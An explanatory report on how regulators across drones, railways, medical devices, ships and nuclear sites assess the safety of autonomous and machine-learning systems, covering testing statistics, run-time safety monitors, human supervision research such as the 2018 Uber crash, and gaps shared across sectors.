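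Limits work only if the machine stays within them. Like the IMO, Hawkins and colleagues want the machine to detect when it reaches the edge of its operating domain, but a drone may be unable to detect when rain has become heavy enough to interfere with its sensors.

### Simulation

A simulator can run millions of flights, including ones too dangerous to fly. EASA accepts simulation as supporting evidence if the designer justifies the validity of the simulated environment. Designers can also replace some flight hours with laboratory hours if they show that the laboratory hours give at least as much confidence in the design.

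One way to check a simulator is to repeat real flights in it, with the same wind, load and route, and compare results such as stopping distance. If the simulator matches all of 300 real flights, it could still be wrong about nearly 1% of similar flights, by the rule of three. Even a million simulated flights without a failure would not show that the drone fails less than once in a million flights, because all the failures could be among the flights the simulator gets wrong. Simulation is therefore much better for finding faults than for proving a very low failure rate.

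Faster testing helps most with systems that make few decisions. For the same target as before, Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day would need just over a year of testing at a tenth of a second per test, while a flight control system receiving ten inputs a second would need over a million years.

### Earlier evidence and conservative Bayesian methods

Engineers usually know something about a machine before they test it. Bayesian methods express that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities that the test results then update, but an optimistic prior produces an optimistic answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, then calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

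*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this to a self-driving car that has driven safely through a winter and now faces summer in the same city. In the example, the assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, but they replace only about 120 summer scenarios.

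Most of that confidence comes from the assessor's starting beliefs. Without them, 200 clean scenarios would support the same claim with only 18% confidence (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). The method makes these beliefs explicit, so a regulator can challenge them, but it can't show that they are correct. The example also assumes the car's software doesn't change, and the researchers leave updates to future work.

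*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found that prior knowledge helps substantially when a system's design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing. It also points out that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of getting such reasons. Prior knowledge is therefore likely to help least with machine-learning systems, where that help is most needed, unless something like EASA's learning assurance can provide strong reasons to expect safety.

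The test records also need enough detail. Suppose a log records four errors in 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor, but not whether they were needless interventions or missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that such coarse data can lead even a cautious assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, even a detailed log may not show whether braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually in a simulation.

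### Comparison with people, and staged release

Regulators can use the human failure rate as a target, but testing a machine against it is practical only if people fail often enough. Inspectors who find 90% of structural defects miss one in ten, so a company can compare them with an AI system on a few hundred defects. Human drivers cause deaths so rarely that comparing them with an autonomous vehicle takes hundreds of millions of miles. Hawkins and colleagues add that people may not tolerate as much risk from an autonomous machine as from a conventional one, so matching the human rate may not be enough.

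With staged release, a company starts where failures would do little harm and earns permission for riskier operations. In EASA's example, an operator with a SAIL II authorisation flies over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours with no loss of control, it may be allowed to fly at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000, if all other conditions stay the same. The operator also has to show that the more populated areas bring no new hazards, or that it has dealt with them. This is the method's weak point, since they may have taller buildings, more cranes and poorer satellite reception.

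Staged release is a sensible way to gather evidence that no company could collect beforehand, because it exposes few people while the evidence is limited. The 3/n limit still applies, so n hours without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many failure-free hours. An operator that keeps changing its software may never reach the next stage, because hours logged on an earlier version may not count toward the new one.

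### A simple monitor for a complex machine

Train protection systems and the pond robot's whiskers are independent safety monitors, which step in when the main software makes a dangerous mistake. The main standard for using such monitors on drones is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM. It calls the approach run-time assurance. The table applies this approach to a hypothetical drone that must not fly over a motorway.

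| Component | Job | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the work, without having met aviation's usual design standards | Trained navigation software |
| Input manager | Checks data before the assured components use them | Compares satellite position with motion sensors |
| Safety monitor | Detects when the machine is approaching its limits | Calculates the distance to the boundary |
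| Switch | Lets exactly one source control the machine | Disconnects the navigation software |
| Recovery function | Keeps the machine safe | Brakes, hovers and lands |

Every component except the complex function must meet the level of assurance required by the safety assessment. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the complex function would otherwise have needed to meet this level. The benefit is that the monitor and recovery function can be simple enough to verify.

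The designer sets an outer limit that the drone must never cross and a trigger threshold some distance inside it. If the drone flies at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 60 metres to stop (10 + 20²/8), so the threshold must be at least 60 metres inside the limit. If the threshold is set at exactly 60 metres and a tailwind pushes the drone to 25 metres per second, it needs about 91 metres to stop and overshoots the limit by about 31. In ASTM's terms, the whole run-time assurance system has failed, even though the monitor detected the problem and the recovery function started. A larger margin would prevent this but interrupt more flights that were in no danger.

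ASTM also requires designers to work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which a monitor can detect the misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. The drone may operate only in those conditions. For example, if the monitor needs satellite reception and the recovery function works only in moderate wind, the drone must stay where it has both.

The approach predates neural networks in aircraft. In US Air Force F-16s, the pilot is the unassured function, and a system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed.

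### What the monitor saves, and when it fails

Suppose the trained navigation software steers the drone towards the motorway once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to stop it once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the drone crosses the boundary once in a million hours. The company could support each figure with about 3,000 failure-free trials, which is far more practical than flying 3 million failure-free hours to test the combined rate directly.

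A monitor also helps with updates. One aim of F3269 is to let companies improve the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, because the safety argument rests mainly on components that stay the same. But if an update makes the navigation software head for the motorway ten times as often, the drone will cross the boundary ten times as often, so the company still has to test each new version. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function.

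The argument holds only if the monitor can detect the hazard. A boundary monitor would not have prevented Amazon's collisions with the crane in Tolleson if the crane stood inside the permitted area. Monitoring whether a garden is clear of children is almost as hard as the task of the software that the monitor checks, and EASA's delegated oversight has the same difficulty.

A safe action must also exist. Just as a ship can't anchor in deep water, an airliner can't stop in mid-air.

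Finally, the monitor must not fail for the same reason as the software. The lidar on Amazon's two MK30s at Pendleton wrongly indicated that the drones were on the ground, and a monitor that relied on the same lidar would probably have made the same error. In the motorway example, if 1% of the navigation errors come from a fault that also disables the monitor, the drone will cross the boundary about once every 91,000 hours, 11 times the allowed rate.

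Testing can't easily rule out such shared faults. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours and several versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assumed the versions failed independently would underestimate the risk more than 300-fold. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

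A simple monitor is more likely to be independent than a second copy of the same program, because it does a different job and can use different sensors. Regulators therefore have to examine the design as well as the test results. For the stricter levels of containment, EASA says that no single failure should take the drone beyond its ground risk buffer, and suggests an independent system that ends the flight. The UK CAA also calls for tests in which engineers deliberately cause failures, since ordinary flights may rarely trigger a protective device.

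ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function. In one example Nagarajan and colleagues describe, an autopilot learns in flight and the pilot is the last backup, able to disconnect it or take the controls. That protects the aircraft only if the pilot notices the problem in time.

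## Can human supervisors do what the rules expect of them?

Safety rules rely on many people as a last resort, such as a pilot who has to disconnect a faulty autopilot. Under EASA's Level 2, a pilot supervises the AI system. Under the shipping code, every ship has a human master, who may be ashore. In medicine, a doctor still decides on treatment after software has marked a scan. To prevent an accident, each of them has to notice the problem, understand it well enough to choose a response, and act in time.

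### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The case comes from road transport, but the car's operator had a job much like the supervision that other sectors rely on. She sat in the driver's seat of a modified Volvo that drove itself along a mapped route, and she was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

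| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 seconds | Leaves a curve, after which an attentive driver would normally see the pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognises that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
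| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Still moving at about 39 mph | Begins to steer |

Uber had designed the one-second pause to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the crash, and by then it no longer could. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated how its braking system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

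With that system off, the operator was the last protection. An attentive person would have had two to four seconds to respond, but she was streaming a television show and had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The alert gave her 0.2 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to take over a car.

The operator in the Tempe car broke Uber's rules, but Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. It had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier. A camera pointed at the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, even though occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB concluded from earlier research that people monitoring automation for failures "are very poor at this task", and that they get worse as the automation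 improves, because rare failures give them little reason to keep watching.

### Noticing a rare failure

Research on this problem goes back to Norman Mackworth's studies of radar operators in the 1940s. *Underload on the Road* explains that people get worse at detecting rare signals over time, mostly in the first 15 minutes, and that undemanding tasks make the decline more likely. Supervising a reliable machine is undemanding, so it makes this decline more likely too.

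Results from recent experiments are more mixed. In a driving simulator, *Mind the road* found no overall decline in how quickly people detected hazards, although their responses slowed slightly over time when the car was partly driving itself. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), 32 people monitored simulated ferries for either 5 or 30 minutes before an emergency. The longer wait affected their boredom but only slightly affected their performance. However, monitoring for half an hour in a laboratory is much easier than monitoring for a full shift on a route the supervisor has already watched dozens of times.

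### Noticing wrong advice

Radiologists using AI have a different problem, because they get advice on case after case and have to notice when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

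| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the advice was wrong. These figures probably overstate the harm from wrong advice, because correct advice may have raised the scores in the middle column. The simulated product was wrong in 30% of the later cases, so the results do not show how often a real product would mislead doctors.

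A smaller experiment did compare the same readers with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in arteries, in 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. This is weak evidence that AI mistakes don't mislead experts, because the study had only three readers at each level of experience and AI mistakes did mislead experts in the mammography experiment.

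Warning doctors about the software may not stop them from relying on it too heavily. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable.

AI can still improve doctors' results overall. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers than those without it. But a regulator can't assume that doctors will catch most of the software's mistakes just because they make the final decision.

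### Understanding what has gone wrong

A supervisor who hears an alarm still has to work out what it means. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about emergencies in which a junior officer had called them to the bridge. Like the supervisor of an autonomous ship, a captain in this position has not been running the ship and must quickly catch up.

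The captains estimated that they needed about 3 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand an emergency, and some needed up to 10. These estimates are only a rough guide to how long a remote operator would need, because they rely on memory and include the walk to the bridge. The captains' views on alarms may be more useful, because an uncrewed ship has no officer to explain the problem. In 37 of their most stressful cases, they rated the officer's explanation as effective in 27 and the bridge's automatic messages and alarms as effective in only 18.

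Understanding the problem doesn't guarantee a good response either. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites studies in which drivers who understood the situation better did not always take over faster or more safely. It suggests that spare mental capacity matters more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, doctors in training were shown an AI's risk estimates. When the estimate was wrong but they had classified the image correctly, they still followed the estimate in choosing the patient's care 19.4% of the time.

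### Acting in the time available

Most research on takeover times concerns cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and reported that studies' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 80 metres in the mean time and nearly 600 metres in the longest average time.

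A warning timed for the average driver would come too late for many drivers, because some take much longer to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, even without an emergency. Some cars give even the average driver too little time. In road tests of two vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the warning came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

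Ships usually move more slowly, but their operators may need longer to take over. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) studied collision scenarios with 32 participants, half qualified navigators and half video gamers. In each scenario, a ferry stopped to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of a second. The operator had 20 or 60 seconds to take over before the collision.

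| Time available | Ferries supervised | Took over in time with a warning | Took over in time without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | One or three | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from only a few trials, and operators with three ferries also had heavier traffic to watch. Still, the extra 40 seconds made a large difference, while the navigators did no better than the gamers.

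The ferry was sometimes too close to another boat even when the supervisor took over in time. Cheng and colleagues also checked its distance from both boats at the moment of takeover, counting roughly the combined length of the two vessels as safe. In their model, the chance of a takeover that was both timely and at a safe distance was about 69% with 60 seconds available and about 20% with 20 seconds.

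### One supervisor, several machines

Companies can save more on staff if each operator supervises several machines. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a proposal for one operator to supervise six ships in quiet open water, spending about 10 minutes an hour on each. A problem that arose just after the operator moved on could go unseen for 50 minutes unless the ship raised an alarm. The review adds that with current interfaces, operators have difficulty monitoring even one uncrewed ship effectively.

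The same problem would affect drones. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, and each needs three minutes of help once every ten hours. While the supervisor is helping one drone, there is about a 9% chance that another will need help too. That assumes the problems are independent, but if a sudden storm affects the whole fleet, most of the drones will have to manage without help.

### What would help, and what the rules require

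Better alerts and displays can help a supervisor notice and understand a problem. Veitch and colleagues found that operators performed worse without a decision support system. But an alert can't warn a supervisor about something the machine hasn't detected, such as a fishing boat that a ship's camera system has missed.

Limits on workload and minimum warning times address the difficulties found in the ferry experiment. Liang and colleagues propose that a car predict how much warning its driver will need and add a margin. If the margin is too long, drivers may treat the warning as a false alarm. The prediction would also have to work for slow-reacting drivers, who are most at risk from a late warning.

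Training is easier to require, but the evidence that it works is weaker. Experienced radiologists were somewhat less likely to be misled by wrong advice, but experience made no clear difference in the ferry experiment. Uber's operator had completed at least three weeks of training, which included practice with dummies that imitated jaywalking pedestrians.

The most dependable remedy is a design that stays safe even if the human doesn't take over quickly. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes that an AI model choose one cautious manoeuvre for a ship to carry out after an alert, until the operator responds. The operator can still override it immediately. After the Tempe crash, Uber kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on and removed the one-second pause. It also limited its tests to 25 mph and put a second person back in the car.

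Such designs still need a safe action to take. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) cite a driverless taxi in San Francisco that stopped on streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes, until an employee came to move it (*Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*).

The rules and guidance discussed in earlier sections give these remedies very different weight.

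| Remedy | Example from the sector rules | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | An autonomous ship should notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state | Voluntary code |
| Workload limits | The flag state should consider remote operators' workload, but the shipping code sets no maximum number of ships | Voluntary code |
| Minimum warning time | A failed AI system on a nuclear site should give the operator enough time to decide, with no figure specified | Advice from a regulatory sandbox |
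| Training | A drone operator must train its crew, with stronger evidence at higher risk levels | Condition of approval under SORA |
| Design that does not need a rapid takeover | At the stricter containment levels, no single failure should take a drone beyond its ground risk buffer | Condition of approval under SORA |

EASA's proposed requirements on pilot supervision are not yet in force. In rail, the Rail Safety and Standards Board's *Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence* (2026) provides voluntary principles for companies.

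The rules in this table firmly require training but set no numerical limits on the time available or the number of machines, even though the time available had the largest effect in the ferry experiment. One reason rules are stricter about training may be that a training record is easy to check, while the time a supervisor needs varies with the machine, the place and the person. A regulator could still require each applicant to measure that time in tests with ordinary operators who don't know when the failure will come.

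### Preventing accidents and assigning responsibility

Rules can name a human supervisor to prevent accidents or to make someone answerable for them, and a supervisor may serve one purpose without the other.

If the supervisor is a safety measure, the applicant should have to show how often supervisors catch the machine's mistakes, just as it would have to for an independent safety monitor. In the earlier motorway example, the monitor limited the drone to about one motorway crossing every million hours. If the monitor were replaced by a person who misses one problem in four, as some ferry operators did, the same drone would cross about once every 4,000 hours.

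It makes sense to hold people responsible for decisions they have the time and authority to make. A ship's master, for example, can refuse to sail with a broken radar, and a hospital manager can stop using a tool that makes too many mistakes. It is much less reasonable to hold someone responsible for failing to do what hardly anyone could have done in the time available.

Uber's operator falls between these cases because she chose to watch a television show, but Uber had also decided to rely on her alone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the agency named the supervisor as the cause even though it recognised that loss of vigilance was inevitable on such a repetitive route.

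The NTSB can reply that it does not assign legal blame, and that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Green's objection is still reasonable, because the agency called the operator's distraction a typical effect of relying on automation, and Uber could have planned for it. The agency addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations (Uber, government bodies and an association of state vehicle regulators). It asked Arizona to let companies test on public roads only after they had explained how they would manage inattentive operators.

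## Which requirements recur across the sectors, and what do they leave out?

On 2 September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies met engineers and researchers in Manchester to discuss how a company could show that an autonomous inspection robot is safe. The six bodies were the HSE, the ONR, the CAA, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency and the Environment Agency. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler et al., 2025) summarises the discussion, which is unusually direct evidence of what regulators in different sectors want.

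The organisers asked what makes it hard to assure the safety of an autonomous robot, what evidence to expect in its safety case, and whether that case should differ from one for a machine that people operate. Speakers from the six bodies addressed the first two questions. Groups then discussed all three, using four robots as examples.

| Robot | Task | A point the group raised |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled railway robot | Look for landslips and overgrown vegetation beside the track | It may meet trespassers, whom people often handle better |
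| Wheeled nuclear robot | Photograph a room containing radioactive material | Mapping errors could make it miss part of the inspection |
| Pair of underwater robots | Examine and pinch the supports of a pier | They must perform a repetitive task without getting worse at it |
| Firefighting drone | Patrol set locations, find fires and put them out | Its safety case must cover unsafe decisions as well as technical failures |

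Participants from several sectors wanted the same kinds of evidence: hazard analysis, compliance with standards, a mixture of simulation, physical tests and real-world trials, and proof that operators can intervene effectively. They also thought the safety case should show how the robot handles failures and unexpected conditions when no human is overseeing it.

These last two expectations are hard to meet together. A company would have to say which failures the operator will handle and which the robot will handle alone, and the research on human supervisors suggests giving the operator only a few.

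The one-day workshop involved only one country and only inspection robots, and no medical regulator took part. The organisers kept the answers anonymous by grouping them under the themes of their own research project, so readers can't tell whether the rail and nuclear bodies disagreed about anything. Regulators can also easily agree on points this general, since none is likely to argue against testing. The differences between the sectors are clearer in their rules.

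### The five sectors compared

The table combines binding rules with voluntary codes, proposals and advice. Nuclear sites represent hazardous work in general, because HSE rarely approves machines in advance.

| | Drones | Railways | Medical devices | Ships | Nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator approves | The operation, plus the drone's design at higher risk levels | Trains and railway companies | The product for a stated use | Each ship and its remote operations centre | The company that runs the site, whose safety case ONR assesses |
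| Safety benchmark | Less than one death on the ground per million flight hours | A code of practice, a similar system in use or a calculated risk | For most US devices, a similar device already on the market | A conventional ship | Risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Operating limits | A mapped flight area with a buffer | Fences and signalling on metros; case by case on open lines | The intended use | An envelope for the ship and a domain for each system | Barriers and guards described in the safety case |
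| Human role | A trained crew with contingency procedures | Anything from a driver to no staff on board | A doctor usually makes the final decision | A master responsible at all times, possibly ashore | An operator who can take over, and staff who can retrieve the robot |
| Changes | Earlier test hours may not count for a new version | Independent assessment of significant changes | A new application, unless an approved plan covers the change | A new survey after major modifications | Restrictions on changes to safety systems |
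| Continual learning | Outside EASA's AI proposal | No specific rule | Possible in the US under an approved plan | No specific provision | Discouraged, and hard to justify for safety functions |
| Incident reporting | Independent investigators publish findings on serious accidents | Independent investigators publish findings on serious accidents | Makers must report adverse events | Flag states investigate serious accidents; ships keep operating data for at least 30 days | The company must record and report incidents |

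Six requirements recur in some form: operating limits, more evidence where the possible harm is greater, protection that doesn't depend on the complex software, a human who can intervene, control over changes, and records of what went wrong.

Shipping has the most developed operating limits. The MASS Code calls for one response when a system leaves its own domain and another when a ship leaves its envelope. Medicine is weakest here, because software may be unable to detect whether a doctor is using it as intended. For example, a tool tested only on adults might still return a result for a child's scan.

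Drone regulators have gone furthest in matching evidence to risk. SORA sets a required level of robustness for each of its 17 safety objectives. Shipping rules are the least precise. Under the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), the level of detail in an application should be proportional to the ship's complexity, novelty and risk, but the flag state has to decide what that means.

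Railways have the best independent safeguard in their train protection systems. In medicine, the doctor is often the only safeguard, and a doctor who has already seen the software's answer is not fully independent of it, as the mammography experiment with deliberately wrong advice showed.

Shipping has the most detailed rules about the humans in charge. A remote centre that operates several ships should have a staffing document for each ship and an overall plan approved by every flag state that issued one of those documents. But these documents don't show that an operator could take over in time. Nuclear regulators have the least developed rules on supervision, partly because they prefer safety not to depend on human action at all. That may be the better policy, because people are poor at supervising reliable machines.

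For changes, medicine is well ahead because of the FDA's change control plans. Shipping is weakest, because its code is unclear about retrained software.

Aviation has the strongest record of learning from accidents. For example, when Amazon's drones fell, the NTSB traced the probable cause to a software update. The record is weakest in medicine, where almost all adverse event reports on AI devices concern a handful of products.

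Regulators do not yet commonly require detailed evidence about how a component was trained. EASA has the most complete method, but its proposal is not yet law, and the shipping code has no provisions on training data. Even in aviation, experience is limited. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance only up to level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, and only for certain applications, such as classifying runway signs.

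### Why the sectors differ

Some of the differences come from older regulation. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) points out that high-hazard industries had distinct regulatory systems before AI arrived, and that these tend to shape how each industry governs AI. ONR already judged safety cases from site operators, so it asks for a safety case for a robot. The FDA already compared new devices with old ones, so it does the same for software that reads scans.

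The rules also depend on how far an operator can control the machine's surroundings. A metro operator can fence its track and a mine can control who enters, so their regulators can rely on keeping people away from the machine. Main-line railways and ships can't do this. Drone operators are in between, because they can't close off the airspace but can often choose to fly over fields instead of streets, which is why regulators assess the particular operation.

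The number of machines affects what kind of evidence is practical. Large ships are expensive and relatively few, so a flag state can examine them one at a time but can't wait the decades it would take to measure the rate of serious collisions between them. A medical device maker may sell the same software to hundreds of hospitals and can test it on hundreds of stored scans before release, so medical regulators can ask for a measured error rate.

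Aviation, rail and shipping also had accident investigators long before they had AI. An investigator can recover a crashed drone and reconstruct its last few seconds. When AI misses a bleed on a scan, the harm is harder to trace because there is no wreckage and the patient might have become worse anyway. The United States has no comparable independent agency to investigate medical devices, so the FDA depends heavily on reports from manufacturers and hospitals.

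Ships need international rules most, because they spend much of their time outside the waters of the country that certified them. The resolution adopting the shipping code urges governments to facilitate the safe operation of autonomous ships, but lets each government require additional measures in its own jurisdiction. Wording tends to be broad when many states must agree on it. ONR's principles are also mostly goal-based, but ONR alone interprets them and can ask the same few companies for more detail.

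### Five gaps the sectors share

Few rules cover systems that keep learning in service. Suppose a hospital retrains its bleed detector every month on the radiologists' final reports. In one month, 100 patients have small bleeds and the detector flags 80 of them. Radiologists find 15 of the other 20 but miss five, so five scans with bleeds enter the training data labelled as clean. The next version may then be more likely to miss similar bleeds, and radiologists who trust it may miss more of them too. The FDA's approach could catch this if the company tests each version on scans labelled by independent experts, including enough with small bleeds. EASA's proposal excludes learning in service, guidance for nuclear sites discourages it, and the rail and shipping rules don't specifically address it. Caution is reasonable for now, but companies in these four sectors have no clear way to get such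 a system approved.

Regulators mostly assess one machine or operation at a time, even though several machines can create a hazard together. Thieme and colleagues describe how more than half a dozen driverless taxis stopped on a San Francisco street in June 2022 and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees moved them. One stopped taxi would have been a nuisance, but a group could block an ambulance. The taxis were within their operating limits, and stopping is the usual fallback, so a safety case for a single taxi could look sound and still miss the problem. SORA also leaves out collisions between two drones.

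A company may also buy a component without learning what its supplier assumed. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of an infrared camera that detects workers only if enough of their body heat reaches it, so the robot's manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. A manufacturer that doesn't know this could sell the robot to a cold store where everybody wears insulated clothing. The paper proposes that suppliers provide their own safety cases, with guarantees and assumptions that the manufacturer can link to the rest of the system. This is a good solution when suppliers cooperate, but it gives a small robot maker no power over a large supplier that refuses.

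Incident data are too sparse and inconsistent to show how well the rules work. Nobody was directly injured in the San Francisco blockage, so a system that counted only injuries would have missed it. In shipping, the IMO has not yet agreed on what governments and companies should report under the voluntary code, so one owner might record every brief loss of connection while another records only those that trigger a fallback state. The second owner's fleet could then look safer even if its connections were worse.

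Thieme and colleagues also found too little historical data to compare autonomous systems with human-operated ones. One alternative they discuss is comparing behaviour. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, for example, includes a model of a careful and competent human driver that engineers can compare the system with. Such a model helps where experts can agree on what a competent person would do, but writing one for every situation a ship's master might face is hard.

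The evidence that regulators lack specialists is more indirect. ORR sought outside help with its digital safety strategy, and ONR relied on a consultancy to review its principles for machine learning. Hiring outside experts doesn't prove that a regulator is short of its own, and may be an efficient way to get advice. A shortage would matter when somebody has to judge an application. An inspector with a good list of questions can ask whether a company tested its obstacle detector on separate data, but it takes more expertise to notice that the supposedly separate images came from the same train journeys as the training set. Without that expertise, a regulator has to rely more on assessors and companies that may have an interest in approval.

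### Could one standard serve every sector?

Several groups have written guidance for more than one sector. The Safety-Critical Systems Club is a professional network of engineers, academics and regulators. SCSC (2022) sets out 44 objectives at three levels:

- 19 for the trained component and the software and hardware that run it, such as protecting against the effects of a change in the input data;
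- 11 for the architecture around it, such as tolerating incorrect outputs;
- 14 for the whole machine, such as making only reasonable safety demands on the people who interact with it.

All the objectives apply at every level of risk, but riskier systems need more evidence. In a two-level illustration, a developer would test the component's requirements at the basic level, and an independent party would do so at the highest level.

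SCSC's safety assurance objectives for autonomous systems cover more of the shared gaps than most sector rules do. One objective is that inappropriate or unauthorised adaptations do not occur, and another is that interactions with other items preserve safety. But SCSC acknowledged that it was often unclear how best to meet an objective or show that a system meets it, and that the guidance on learning in service remained "somewhat opaque". It also did not yet consider the objectives proven through use. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) still leaves the details of certification to each sector.

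York's SACE method gives more help with building the argument. Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into eight stages, from describing the operating context to verifying the finished machine, and provide a reusable argument structure for each. A company can use the stages and structures alongside its existing safety process, with the SCSC objectives as complementary guidance.

SACE, however, covers only work done before the machine enters service, and it does not explicitly deal with the extra risks when several autonomous machines collaborate. It also relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe". Leaving that definition to others is sensible, but the definition is one of the main things on which the five sectors differ.

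The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are working on something closer to a common technical standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes using AI inside a safety function, using a conventional safety function to protect against an AI system, and using AI to design safety functions. The distinction is useful in any sector. For example, a neural network that stops a robot near people needs much stronger evidence than one that steers the robot while a simple laser scanner provides the protection.

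That document is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are following it with a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, titled *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 is meant to contain the requirements. Part 3, which will give examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series will cover all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning.

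Many engineering methods can probably transfer between sectors. *The Safety of Autonomy* argues that established principles, such as looking for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems, although the methods need additions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects that used the same monitoring software. One monitored a robot arm for catching space debris, and the other checked the distance between a simulated warehouse robot and a person. In the first, the monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. Tests on the physical arm also revealed problems with requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation, so each machine still needs testing even when the tool is shared.

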